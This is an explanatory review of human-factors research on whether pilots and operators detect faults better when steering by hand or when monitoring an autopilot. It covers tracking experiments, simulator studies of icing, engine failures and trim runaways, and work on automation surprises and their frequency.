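In 1980 the same researchers tried to separate the roles of feel and sight by giving people a second task, either mental arithmetic or tracking. According to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, mental arithmetic made monitors worse at noticing faults, but the added tracking task did not. For people who were steering, it was the added tracking task that made them worse. Two tasks usually interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources, so the researchers concluded that monitors detected faults by perceiving and thinking, while people who steered used the resources that control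 responses. They took this as evidence that people who steer detect faults through proprioception.

Micalizzi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (1981), written with Wickens's guidance, supports the claim about monitors. He combined fault detection with a memory task. The two tasks competed when he made the memory task harder to perceive, but he found no sign of competition when he made responding to it harder.

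The part about steering is less certain. A second tracking task makes people steer worse, as it did in 1977, and a fault is harder to see when the cursor is already wandering. The task might also make it harder for people to remember their own commands. That would hinder anyone who notices faults by comparing the cursor with the command they have just given, even if they don't rely on the feel of the controls.

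The earlier experiments don't fit the division between hand and eye either. In 1977, the second tracking task harmed detection about equally whether people were steering or monitoring. In the transfer study, Kessel and Wickens found that it did no harm to people in their first three days of monitoring. But in the last three days it harmed detection about as much for people who were monitoring as for those who were steering, although the people monitoring had no steering movements to feel. Interference from a hand task is therefore not a reliable sign of proprioception.

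### A stick with no resistance, and a stick with no effect

Kessel and Wickens also tested the proprioceptive explanation directly, in a 1978 report that Gawron describes. People did the tracking task with a stick that resisted with 520 grams of force (about 5 newtons) and with one that did not resist. They detected faults just as well without the resistance, although the researchers had expected them to notice fewer faults or notice them later.

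This result is evidence against force as the cue, but it doesn't show much about position and movement, because a person moving a free stick still feels the wrist and arm move. Force may still help people find other faults. The change in the cursor required quicker, earlier movements, which a person can feel without a spring. An offset like the one in the worked example requires a steady 10 newtons, and a free stick would remove that cue.

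An experimenter has to disconnect the hand from the display to test whether hand movement by itself helps people detect faults. *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) describes two such experiments with a single-axis tracking task. The experiments may come from a study it cites by Young and Tada, then in preparation, on the role of hand movement in detecting changed dynamics.

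One experiment compared three groups. The first steered with a working stick. The second moved a stick that had no effect, but believed they were in control because the screen replayed the error of someone who was steering. The third only watched. When the dynamics changed, people with a working stick noticed in about one second. People with the dead stick took about 50% longer, and people who only watched took three to five times as long as those with a working stick.

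In the other experiment, each person took all three roles. In the dead-stick runs, the stick worked until two seconds before the change, when the screen switched to a recording. With a working stick, people noticed the change within a second in about 70% of runs. With the dead stick, they took three to five seconds to reach the same percentage, about as long as when they only watched.

Hand movement may help a little by itself, because in the three-group experiment people with a dead stick noticed faults much faster than people who only watched. The benefit disappeared when the stick stopped working partway through a run. Perhaps people had already begun to suspect that the screen was not responding to them, which made a further change harder to recognise.

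In both experiments, people detected faults clearly better with a working stick than with a dead one. People with a dead stick could feel their hand move but couldn't see what their own commands did, because the cursor was following someone else's commands. The most consistently supported explanation is therefore that people who steer notice a mismatch between a command and its result. This requires knowing what the command was, which they might know from feeling their hand move or from remembering what they intended. None of these experiments separates the two.

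### Pilots on a simulated approach

The MIT group studied a much busier task. In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977), pilots flew simulated landings in low visibility. Gawron reports that 15 professional pilots took part and that the autopilot flew the whole aeroplane, only the pitch axis, only the lateral axis or neither, depending on the approach. The wind ranged from calm to a tailwind at 45 degrees with gusts of up to 30 knots. On some approaches a fault developed in one axis.

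Pilots noticed a fault significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the faulty axis than when they were flying it by hand. They missed some faults altogether, all of them on axes they were flying by hand.

Hand-flying kept the pilots busier, but this was not the main reason they were worse at noticing faults. Ephrath and Curry measured workload by how quickly a pilot responded to an unrelated signal, and found that it was lowest when pilots only monitored and highest when they were actively flying. (Gawron's review reverses this result.) Stronger gusts raised the workload and made pilots slower to notice faults. But when Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of who was flying, who was flying had the dominant effect.

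The way the faults worked may explain this. Ephrath and Young report that when the autopilot was flying the faulty axis, it steered the aeroplane slowly off course. When the pilot was flying that axis, the flight director gave wrong guidance instead, and a pilot who followed it would drift off course at the same rate. A lateral fault put the aeroplane about 1.25 degrees off the runway's radio beam after 100 seconds, and a pitch fault put it 0.35 degrees off the approach path after 30 seconds.

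A pilot who followed the flight director carefully therefore flew off course while making normal hand movements. The flight director took most of the pilot's attention and showed that they were flying well. To find the fault, they had to look at the course needles instead, and a monitor had more time to do that. The feel of the controls could not have revealed the fault, because the controls and the aeroplane were working normally. Wickens and Kessel make a similar point about an earlier study by Ephrath. Pilots didn't have to change how they steered to correct for the drift, so proprioception probably gave them little or no information about it.

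### Can workload reconcile the results?

In a 1981 passage that Gawron quotes, William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. He suggested that steering helps if it provides cues that directly reveal the fault and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, he thought, it only distracts the person from looking for faults.

Thomas Sheridan had given a similar guideline in 1976. He thought a person should steer when the error on the display doesn't give them enough information, or when their own inputs can serve as test signals. He thought the machine should steer when steering would take so much of the person's attention that they couldn't look at other important displays. Test signals could be especially useful for detecting a change in how a vehicle responds, because a person who is steering can move the control and see what happens. Kessel and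 Wickens list this among the advantages of steering, but their experiments did not measure it separately.

In a 1976 passage that Micalizzi quotes, Curry and Ephrath predicted that monitors would notice faults sooner if the steering displays needed a lot of attention, if the person steering adapted slowly, or if ordinary variation in the control signal hid the effect of the fault.

Gawron finds Rouse's suggestion "eminently plausible", and it does fit the main results. But Rouse was explaining results that he already knew, and the experiments differ in too many ways to test his explanation:

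| Experiment | Fault | What the monitor watched | Who noticed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (1969), as Wickens and Kessel describe it | Sudden change in dynamics | The tracking error of a person who adapted to the fault | People steering; monitors took two to five times as long |
| Wickens and Kessel | Sudden change in dynamics | An autopilot that did not adapt | People steering |
| Ephrath and Curry | Slow deviation from course | An autopilot that followed the wrong course | People monitoring |

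A proper test would vary the type of fault and the workload independently in the same task, but none of these experiments did. Wickens and Kessel varied the workload but used only one type of fault, and Ephrath and Curry varied the wind but used only slow deviations.

The limited evidence gives little support to the workload part of Rouse's proposal. Adding a second task in the five-student experiment did not reduce the advantage of steering. In a three-person version, which Wickens and Kessel (1977) presented at a conference under the same title, the advantage grew as the load increased. In the transfer study, the second task harmed detection somewhat more in the manual mode, as Rouse would expect, but people who steered still did better. Ephrath and Curry separated workload from who was flying, which also suggests that workload was not the main reason for their result.

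Another experiment in Gawron's review suggests that having less to do can make people worse at noticing faults. Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand. People noticed 70% of engine malfunctions when they also handled the engine-status task themselves, but fewer than 40% when automation handled it and they only monitored it. The feel of a control is unlikely to explain this, since the engine-status task doesn't involve steering. People may pay closer attention to a task when they are responsible for it.

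The part of Rouse's proposal about cues has better support. Steering helped people detect faults that changed how the vehicle responded to commands, but not faults in which the vehicle responded normally to wrong guidance. The monitors' cues also differed between the experiments. Young's monitors watched the error of a person who was adapting, so part of the evidence disappeared as they watched. Wickens and Kessel's monitors had an easier job because the autopilot they watched did not adapt, so the full error stayed on the screen.

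A constant actuator offset differs from both types of fault. A person steering against such an offset has to keep pushing, so Wickens and Kessel's argument that a bias gives little proprioceptive information doesn't apply. If the offset is large enough and comes on fairly quickly, a pilot could feel it with their eyes closed. Someone who is only watching may find it harder to notice than the faults studied in Illinois and at MIT, because the autopilots in those studies left the effects visible on the display.

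## How do pilots find and correct faults behind an autopilot?

The Illinois and MIT experiments did not include slow changes in the aeroplane itself, the kind of fault that an autopilot masks best. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested twenty airline pilots on such faults at TU Delft. Each pilot faced an engine failure and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once while watching the autopilot.

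### Two slow faults in a light twin

The moving-base simulator behaved like a Piper Seneca, a light aeroplane with two propellers. Its column was back-driven. The autopilot controlled the elevator and ailerons but left the throttles to the pilot.

In the engine failure, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. A pilot flying by hand felt the aeroplane roll and yaw to the left, and without correction the bank would have reached 45 degrees after 22 seconds. The autopilot held the heading by gradually turning the control wheel 30 degrees to the right. Whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying, the reading on the engine's manifold pressure gauge (a measure of its power) fell within about 14 seconds.

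The ice made the elevator less effective, so the nose slowly rose. The autopilot pushed the column forward to hold the nose down and ran out of travel after 92 seconds. If the pilot still did nothing, the aeroplane stalled. The cockpit had no indicator for the trim or the elevator, so the column was almost the only sign of trouble until then.

The experimenters told the pilots they were there to judge the simulator's realism, and asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot. They took the detection times from the sound recording and afterwards asked each pilot what had first alerted them to the fault. The medians below come from van den Eijkel's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (2023).

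| Fault | Who was flying | Mean (s) | Median (s) | Range (s) | First cue, by number of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 | 20.5 | 9–39 | Manifold pressure 13, airspeed 5, movement of the aeroplane 2 |
| Engine failure | Pilot | 20.8 | 21 | 8–42 | Roll and yaw, or having to correct them 13, manifold pressure 7 |
| Ice | Autopilot | 77.7 | 79.5 | 52–95 | Movement of the column 12, nose rising as the stall began 8 |
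| Ice | Pilot | 69.8 | 74 | 37–92 | Having to trim nose-down again and again 20 |

For the engine failure, it made no significant difference whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying (p = 0.888). Pilots noticed the ice about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand (p = 0.058). Van Den Eijkel and colleagues call this marginally significant, a label they had set aside for p-values between 0.05 and 0.06, but with twenty pilots it is weak evidence at best.

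The averages probably understate the difference, though. Pilots who hadn't noticed the ice before the stall noticed it then, so no detection time could be much longer than 92 seconds. Eight pilots on autopilot detected the ice only after it had caused a stall, compared with two flying by hand.

When the engine failed, the autopilot masked the roll, but the gauge still showed the failure, and pilots with less flying to do had time to look at it. No pilot named the column as the first sign, although more than half had their hands on it. If the wheel turned at a steady rate, it had moved only about 7 degrees when the gauge stopped falling. The pilots using the autopilot still had to control their speed themselves, and five of them noticed the failure because their speed was dropping.

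### Hands on the column

While the autopilot flew into the ice, 13 pilots rested their hands on the column and seven kept their hands off. Eleven of the hands-on pilots noticed the fault before the stall, compared with only one of the others. The median detection time was 69 seconds with hands on and 92 seconds with hands off, a significant difference (p = 0.008).

The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who kept them on the controls may have been more watchful to begin with. Several said that their airline recommends keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet, so hand position was partly a matter of habit. The experiment also can't separate the effect of feeling the column move from that of seeing it move. But six of the seven pilots with their hands off missed the column moving all the way forward in plain view, so sight alone seems to be a poor way to detect such a slow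 movement.

One pilot described the cue to van den Eijkel, saying that everything was "hyper-stable", yet the autopilot was holding some forward input, "which was weird". The column's position stood out because the flight was so steady. A pilot flying by hand in rough air would have had many other reasons to push the column forward.

Few pilots could identify the fault. They often diagnosed a runaway trim, a jammed elevator or a shift of cargo or passengers, and only six named ice as a plausible cause. All of those faults require a similar push on the column. Every pilot identified the engine failure, for which they had gauges.

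### When the pilot does the masking

The most surprising result in the study is that two pilots flew into the stall by hand, even though the full force of the fault was passing through their hands. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues think the pilots had been pushing forward or trimming nose-down without being aware of it.

A pilot holding altitude by hand does the same job as the autopilot. When the nose rises a little, the pilot pushes it down, and when the push becomes tiresome, the pilot trims the aircraft to remove the force. Suppose accumulating ice adds half a newton to the required push every second. After 90 seconds, a pilot who never trimmed would be holding 45 newtons and would almost certainly notice. A pilot who trims every ten seconds never holds more than 5 newtons, because each trim returns the force to zero.

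Trimming keeps the control forces light, which makes the next sudden fault easier to feel, but it also removes the evidence of a fault that is still growing. The evidence is then in the trim setting, which this cockpit did not display, so the pilot had to remember having trimmed before, and how often. Pilots who noticed the fault in time did so because they had to trim repeatedly, as no single push was large enough to alarm them.

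The pilot then masks the fault just as the autopilot does. The altitude stays normal and a second pilot watching the instruments would see nothing wrong, while the remaining elevator travel shrinks unnoticed. Unlike the autopilot, however, a pilot can become aware of making the corrections. Some of the Delft pilots became suspicious, stopped trimming, took all force off the column and watched what the aeroplane did. This is a good test for a hidden offset, but a pilot using the autopilot must disconnect it first.

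The idea that pilots corrected the fault without noticing it is inferred from two late detections, which could have another explanation. None of the pilots flew this cockpit in their daily work, and they believed they were judging its realism. A pilot who noticed the constant trimming might have attributed it to a poor simulation and said nothing.

The Piper Seneca II manual tells pilots not to use the autopilot once they see signs of severe icing, because the autopilot may mask what they would otherwise feel through the controls. The Delft results support that rule, but a pilot who follows it still has to keep track of the trimming.

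### An autopilot that goes dead

In the Delft experiment, the autopilot worked properly and the faults were in the aeroplane. Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, studied faults in the autopilot itself. Eighteen pilots, nearly all from airlines, flew 702 automatic approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows.

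The autopilot failed in one of three ways. In a passive failure, it stopped responding to its inputs in pitch or roll. In a "softover", it slowly moved the column (half an inch a second) or the wheel (one degree a second) when it should not have. In the third, it did not begin the flare (the levelling-off just before touchdown) at 50 feet and continued down the glideslope.

Pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive failures, counting as missed any that they had not seen within 30 seconds. They missed only 5 of the 216 softovers. Vreuls and colleagues also varied how much warning the pilots got:

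| Warning | Passive: missed, of 72 | Passive: mean response (s) | Softover: missed, of 72 | Softover: mean response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for autopilot faults | 21 | 15.7 | 2 | 7.2 |
| A general caution light | 16 | 14.3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Caution light and a panel naming the failed axis | 2 | 8.4 | 1 | 7.2 |

Each response time ends when the pilot has called out the failure and disconnected the failed axis. With no warning, the aeroplane descended about 146 feet during the average passive failure and 68 feet during the average softover. These failures began at 450 feet or lower, so a pilot could lose a third or more of the remaining height before acting.

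A pilot can notice a softover because a control moves for no reason. To detect a passive failure, the pilot has to notice that the column did not move when it should have moved in response to a gust or a bend in the path, which requires knowing what the autopilot should have been doing.

Pilots could have felt the softovers through the column, but their own accounts don't directly support this. When pilots responded to a pitch failure, the aeroplane's attitude had changed by only about 0.6 degrees, which Vreuls and colleagues thought too little to alert anybody. Pitch softovers took about six seconds to notice, by which time the column could have travelled nearly three inches. But when asked for their first cue, 40% of the pilots named deviation from the glideslope or the runway's radio beam, and 25% named the flight director. The rest typically said that the aeroplane was wandering or tracking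 badly. Pilots may, however, be poor judges of what first caught their attention.

The caution light helped little, because it indicated only that something was wrong and pilots still had to find out what. The panel showed the failed axis on the button that disconnected it. All the pilots flew the approaches without warnings first, so practice may account for some of the later improvement, but not much, since responses to softovers hardly changed. The only sign of the missing flare was a light that did not come on, and Vreuls and colleagues judged such lights inadequate as warnings below 200 feet.

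The experiment also provides evidence on whether steering helps pilots detect faults. After the pilot disconnected a failed axis and began flying it by hand, the experimenters made one of the captain's instruments fail. Pilots flying one axis by hand missed 58 of 432 such failures, while pilots who were only monitoring missed 2 of 216, which agrees with Ephrath and Curry's result. The comparison is not quite fair, because the pilots flying by hand were always dealing with their second failure of the approach, sometimes as little as 20 seconds after the first.

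### Eight malfunctions in a private aircraft

Airline pilots train regularly and usually fly with a colleague. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, instead tested private and commercial pilots flying alone in a simulator resembling a Piper Malibu, a single-engined aeroplane. The first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24, some of whom had also taken part in the first. Each pilot faced four malfunctions in a flight of just over an hour.

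| Study | Malfunction | Mean response time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autopilot rolls past the intended bank at 6 degrees a second | 5.9 for pilots who disconnected at once, 26.3 for those who overrode it first |
| 1 | Roll sensor fault, 1 degree a second | 11.7 at once, 37.5 after overriding |
| 1 | Pitch sensor fault, nose drifts up at 0.2 degrees a second | 17.7 at once, 46.2 after overriding |
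| 1 | Trim runs away nose-up | 10.5 to first action |
| 2 | Roll servo runs to its stop, 12–15 degrees a second | 3.2 to first action |
| 2 | Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it | 48.8 to first diagnosis |
| 2 | Pitch sensor fault, nose drifts down at 0.2 degrees a second | 16.6 to first action |
| 2 | Trim runs away nose-down | 12.2 to first action |

Pilots responded quickly to obvious faults and slowly to subtle ones, but even some of the quick responses took longer than certifiers assumed. In certification, test pilots allowed one second to notice an obvious malfunction and three more before acting. In the first study, pilots who disconnected the autopilot as soon as they recognised the unwanted roll took nearly six seconds on average. For the roll servo fault in the second study, the median first action came after 3.1 seconds, which was within the allowance, but at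 15 degrees a second the bank reaches 60 degrees in four seconds. Most pilots stayed below 60 degrees because they turned the wheel the other way before or while disconnecting.

Slow detection did not lead to the worst outcomes. In the first study, only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank, and every other recovery stayed within limits. In the second, all 24 pilots recovered from the faults in the roll servo, attitude indicator and pitch sensor. But 13 of the 24 failed to recover from the nose-down trim runaway. They exceeded the aeroplane's speed limit or came within 100 feet of the ground in a steep descent, and the experimenters stopped the simulation.

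A steady high-pitched tone signaled the runaway to half the pilots, but it made no detectable difference. Seven of the 13 failures happened with the tone and six without, and the times to first action were similar. With so few pilots, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, and both groups also had a warning light. Two pilots in the first study never heard the tone, possibly because years of cockpit noise had damaged their hearing at that pitch.

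Most pilots acted within ten seconds but took the wrong action or completed only part of the right one, so a better alarm would have solved only part of the problem. Disconnecting the autopilot did not stop the trim motor. The pilot had to hold down the disconnect button, which interrupted the motor, and then pull the motor's circuit breaker. Only three of the 25 pilots counted in the first study followed this procedure exactly. On average, pilots pulled the breaker about 23 seconds after their first action. They had time for this delay when the trim ran nose-up, but in one nose-down case the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon in less than seven seconds.

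The simulated autopilot also masked the start of the runaway. Beringer and Harris modeled it on an autopilot that disconnects when it detects a trim fault, but they left theirs engaged, as some other autopilots would be. Its pitch servo held the nose steady against the moving trim until it no longer could. AOPA's *Autopilot* describes a similar failure in a Beechcraft Baron, in which an electrical fault slowly ran the trim nose-down while the autopilot held 8,000 feet. The only sign was a small black needle in an inconspicuous place. When the servo reached its load limit, the nose dropped about 45 degrees, and the pilot needed both arms to pull the yoke back.

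### Disconnect or push?

In the first study, some pilots responded to the roll and pitch faults by disconnecting the autopilot as soon as they saw a problem. Others left it engaged and overrode it, either by overpowering the servo or by using control-wheel steering, a mode that lets the pilot steer without disengaging the autopilot. For the fastest of these faults, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected the autopilot at once and ten overrode it. For the slow pitch fault, more than half overrode it, and three never worked out what was wrong and flew by hand with the autopilot still on.

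Pilots who overrode a faulty autopilot before disconnecting it left it connected for 26 to 46 seconds on average, much longer than pilots who didn't override it. Beringer and Harris timed pilots until they disconnected the autopilot, and overriding it first delays that step, so the longer times don't mean that these pilots noticed the fault later.

For the roll sensor fault, pilots who overrode the autopilot had almost twice as many recent hours of instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected it. Many flew for a living, and Beringer and Harris mention that some organisations prefer pilots to "work with" an autopilot that has a mild fault. Owners also have a financial reason to keep watching the fault, because a better description of it makes the repair cheaper.

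Pushing on the control can let a pilot feel whether the servo is resisting, and it keeps the full effect of a masked fault from reaching the pilot all at once. None of the pilots in the first study got into danger by pushing, but Beringer and Harris had chosen mild faults for that study. If the autopilot also controls the trim, pushing has an effect that the pilot may not expect.

### How pushing winds the trim

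Automatic trim relieves the pitch servo of any steady load, including one that comes from the pilot's hand. Suppose that the aeroplane is in trim, the autopilot is holding an altitude, and the pilot pulls on the column with 50 newtons, less than the servo can resist. To keep the altitude, the forces on the column have to cancel:

| Moment | Pilot | Servo | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0 | 0 | 0 |
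| The pilot pulls | 50 back | 50 forward | 0 |
| The trim has run halfway | 50 back | 25 forward | 25 forward |
| The trim has finished | 50 back | 0 | 50 forward |
| The pilot disconnects and lets go | 0 | 0 | 50 forward |

The aeroplane flies level through the first four rows. By the fourth, the pilot is holding the nose up, so the servo carries no load and falsely indicates that the aeroplane is in trim. If the pilot lets go with the autopilot still engaged, the servo takes the load and the trim runs back. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot first, they have to keep pulling with 50 newtons or the nose drops.

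The situation gets worse if the pilot wants to climb and pulls hard enough to overpower the servo. The aeroplane leaves its altitude, so the autopilot keeps pushing forward as hard as it can, say with 100 newtons. The trim keeps running nose-down to relieve this load, which never goes away, and the pilot has to pull harder to compensate. Unless something interrupts the trim, it runs to its stop. If the trim adds 200 newtons at that point, the pilot is pulling with 300. Pressing the disconnect button removes the servo's 100 newtons but leaves the 200 from the trim, about the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase.

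If the pilot pushes on the column instead of pulling, the autopilot trims nose-up, as it did when the first officer pushed before the crash of a China Airlines airliner at Nagoya in 1994. The harder the pilot pushes or pulls, the further the autopilot trims the other way. Resting a hand on the column worked well for the Delft pilots, but Garmin warns about even light pressure, so it is safe only if the hand follows the column without resisting it.

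After disconnecting the autopilot, a pilot may still feel a force on the controls and mistake its cause. Beringer and Harris describe a Beechcraft Bonanza pilot who told air traffic control that he couldn't turn off the autopilot and was struggling with the aeroplane. He crashed on the approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, which required a pull of about 45 pounds (200 newtons) to hold the aeroplane level. Beringer and Harris think the autopilot was probably off by then. The pilot was fighting the trim, which either a runaway motor or his own pulling had wound nose-down.

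In another account they retell, the nose of a Beech Queen Air dropped while the autopilot was on, and it dropped further when the pilot pulled back on the controls. His passenger pulled too, without success. The pilot understood the problem only when he saw the trim wheel turning. Turning off the autopilot did not fix it, and the two of them had to "unplug" the system.

Besides stopping the trim motor and retrimming by hand, a pilot can reduce the force by slowing down, because the trim has more power at high airspeed. The Baron pilot closed the throttles first, and AOPA credits that with saving his life.

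### What alerted volunteers can't show

All these pilots had reason to expect faults. Vreuls and colleagues write that their pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach. The Delft pilots had a fault in six of their eight flights, and had just practised calling out failures on a training flight in which the main display went dark and both engines stopped. Beringer and Harris introduced a malfunction about every 15 minutes.

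In their first study, the longer it had been since a pilot last experienced an autopilot failure, the more slowly that pilot responded to three of the four malfunctions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. A pilot who has had years of trouble-free flights will probably take longer than any of the averages above, but we can't tell how much longer from an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

Van Den Eijkel and colleagues chose faults that every pilot would eventually detect, because they needed a detection time from each pilot. The study's design therefore ensured that all the pilots noticed the faults in the end. A fault that settles at a constant offset, well within the autopilot's authority, may never lead to a stall or anything else that forces the pilot to notice. Such a fault could last the whole flight undetected, so it can't be counted in a study that times detections.

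The simulators used by Vreuls and by Beringer and Harris did not move, so pilots could not feel a sudden roll or drop. In a real aeroplane they might have noticed the fast failures sooner, though probably not the slow ones. The Delft simulator did move, but the pilot sat alone in an unfamiliar light aircraft without an airliner's stall and engine-failure alerts. An airline pilot would have those alerts and a second pilot watching, but also the boredom of a long, routine flight.

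## What is an automation surprise, and how common is it?

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect. Sometimes the automation is working as designed but in a mode the crew did not know about, or it has been compensating for a fault and can no longer do so. Most of the research concerns modes, although two of the papers that shaped it, by Lisanne Bainbridge and Donald Norman, also describe silent compensation.

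### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The remaining work is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, both of which are hard for people to do well.

In experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the results will look acceptable if the controller is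 masking a fault.

Bainbridge likewise wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, so that nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted controllers to watch for unusual movements in the plant's variables and automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over after a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Manual skill also fades without practice, so the operator may not be able to tell whether a poor response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. A pilot who rarely flies by hand could have the same doubt when trying to find a fault by feel.

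Bainbridge offered arguments and examples, and Parasuraman and colleagues later added measurements. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people noticed far fewer engine malfunctions when automation handled the engine task. Gawron reports that pilots noticed fewer than 60% of them, and that in another experiment people noticed a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. These results come from laboratory tasks and don't predict what a crew would notice in flight. But the effect of reliability is worrying, because people have little reason to keep checking a controller that handles nearly everything.

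### Norman's argument

By the late 1980s many people blamed "overautomation" for accidents in high-risk industries. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting, blamed inadequate feedback instead. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who steers by hand keeps comparing the vehicle's state with the desired one and correcting the difference, and so stays informed about both.
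2. When an autopilot makes the corrections, the crew knows about them only from what the equipment shows.
3. The autopilot can compensate for moderate trouble, but it can't handle every abnormality, so people sometimes have to take over.
4. The autopilot needs no report of its own effort to do its job, so a designer can finish the work without providing one.
5. The crew therefore learns of the trouble late, perhaps only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and has little time to find the cause.

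Norman concluded that automation would cause fewer problems if it kept people better informed. He supported this with two thought experiments in which a captain hands over control, to the autopilot in one and to a first officer who flies by hand in the other. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the crew notices only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason.

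The Delft icing experiment comes close to testing this, because the pilots talked as if to a co-pilot. When they flew by hand, most reported the problem before the stall, so a captain beside them would usually have heard about it in time. But on average they spoke up only slightly sooner than with the autopilot on, and two said nothing until the stall. They also had instructions to talk, which a first officer may not have.

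Norman describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The aircraft hit the ground in a quarter of cases, and other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. Norman argues that a lack of feedback causes trouble even without automation. The study also shows that a human pilot can give the rest of the crew as little feedback as an autopilot does.

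A stronger objection is that the feedback was already there. Norman acknowledges that the autopilots he discusses turned the pilots' control wheels as they compensated, so anyone could have seen or felt the correction. He took part in an informal simulator replay of a fuel leak that had unbalanced an airliner. The flight engineer missed the unusual position of the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal run proves little, but most of the Delft pilots who kept their hands off the column missed its movement too. Back-driven controls therefore don't guarantee the kind of feedback Norman wanted, because somebody still has to notice the movement and understand it.

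He thought that providing it in general would take more intelligent automation than anyone could then build. He granted that any competent computer scientist could write a program to detect a growing rudder or control-wheel correction, but the next problem might involve a different system.

### Two kinds of surprise

During the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline crews lose track of modes, the settings that determine whether an autopilot holds, for example, an altitude or a rate of descent. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises this work, including a 1997 chapter on automation surprises that they wrote with Charles Billings.

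In their account, a surprise begins with a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will do. A pilot may have made an entry that has a different effect in the active mode than in the mode the pilot expected. The automation may also have changed mode by itself, following its internal rules and sensor readings. The crew generally misses the gap on the displays and discovers it when the aeroplane flies past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off.

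Woods and Sarter found that automation has the greatest potential to surprise its users when it acts without an immediate command, they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and full-mission simulations, in which crews fly a complete flight in a simulator. They saw a variety of problems directly in the simulations. Similar breakdowns happened occasionally in airline service, and most had no significant consequences, though a few contributed to near misses or accidents. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), another full-mission study, describes a lack of mode awareness as a major problem on modern flight decks and "not simply a pilot problem".

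In 1996 an FAA human-factors team wrote that it "frequently heard about automation 'surprises'" (quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*). Woods and Sarter took part in the team's work, so this is not fully independent support.

A surprise about modes differs from one caused by silent compensation in several ways:

| | Unexpected mode | Silent compensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation does | Pursues a target that the crew didn't expect | Holds the target that the crew expects, against a fault |
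| What the crew has wrong | What the automation is set to do | The condition of the vehicle |
| Where the first sign appears | The mode display, then the flight path | The controller's command, the controls or the trim |
| When the crew usually finds out | When the aeroplane leaves the expected path | When the margin runs out or the autopilot disconnects, unless another cue appears first |

The finding about feedback applies to both. If crews notice surprises mainly from the aeroplane's behaviour, silent compensation is harder to notice, because that behaviour changes last. Woods and Sarter also make this connection, citing Norman to describe crews who take over late from an autopilot that has been compensating for ice or engine trouble. They call the result a "bumpy transfer of control".

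Their remedies for mode confusion help less with silent faults. Fewer modes and better training help a crew predict what the autopilot will do. But a pilot who understands every mode can still fail to notice that the autopilot is holding a third more force than it did an hour ago. The pilot is missing information about the aeroplane, and the autopilot may be doing exactly what the pilot asked. Designers told Woods and Sarter that systems involved in breakdowns had "performed as designed", and the same is usually true of an autopilot that masks a fault.

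Some surprises don't fit neatly into either category. *Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness* (Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues, 2015) describes flight trials of a system that altered pilots' commands to keep an aeroplane within safe limits. The pilots didn't know about these corrections and experienced them as a loss of control, although the system was keeping the aeroplane stable. They could tell that something was wrong, presumably because the aeroplane no longer responded to their inputs as they expected, but they misidentified the cause.

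### How often are pilots surprised?

The most detailed figures come from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots by de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*. They estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

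*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that the pilots in the same survey had a median of 7,500 flying hours and 28 flights a month. Three surprises a year is therefore about one in every 110 flights. Only one surprise led to aircraft damage.

These figures support the claim that, for an individual pilot, automation surprises are frequent and usually harmless. But at the same rates, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, up to 300 of them involving an undesired state. The number of separate events would be lower, since two pilots can be surprised by the same one.

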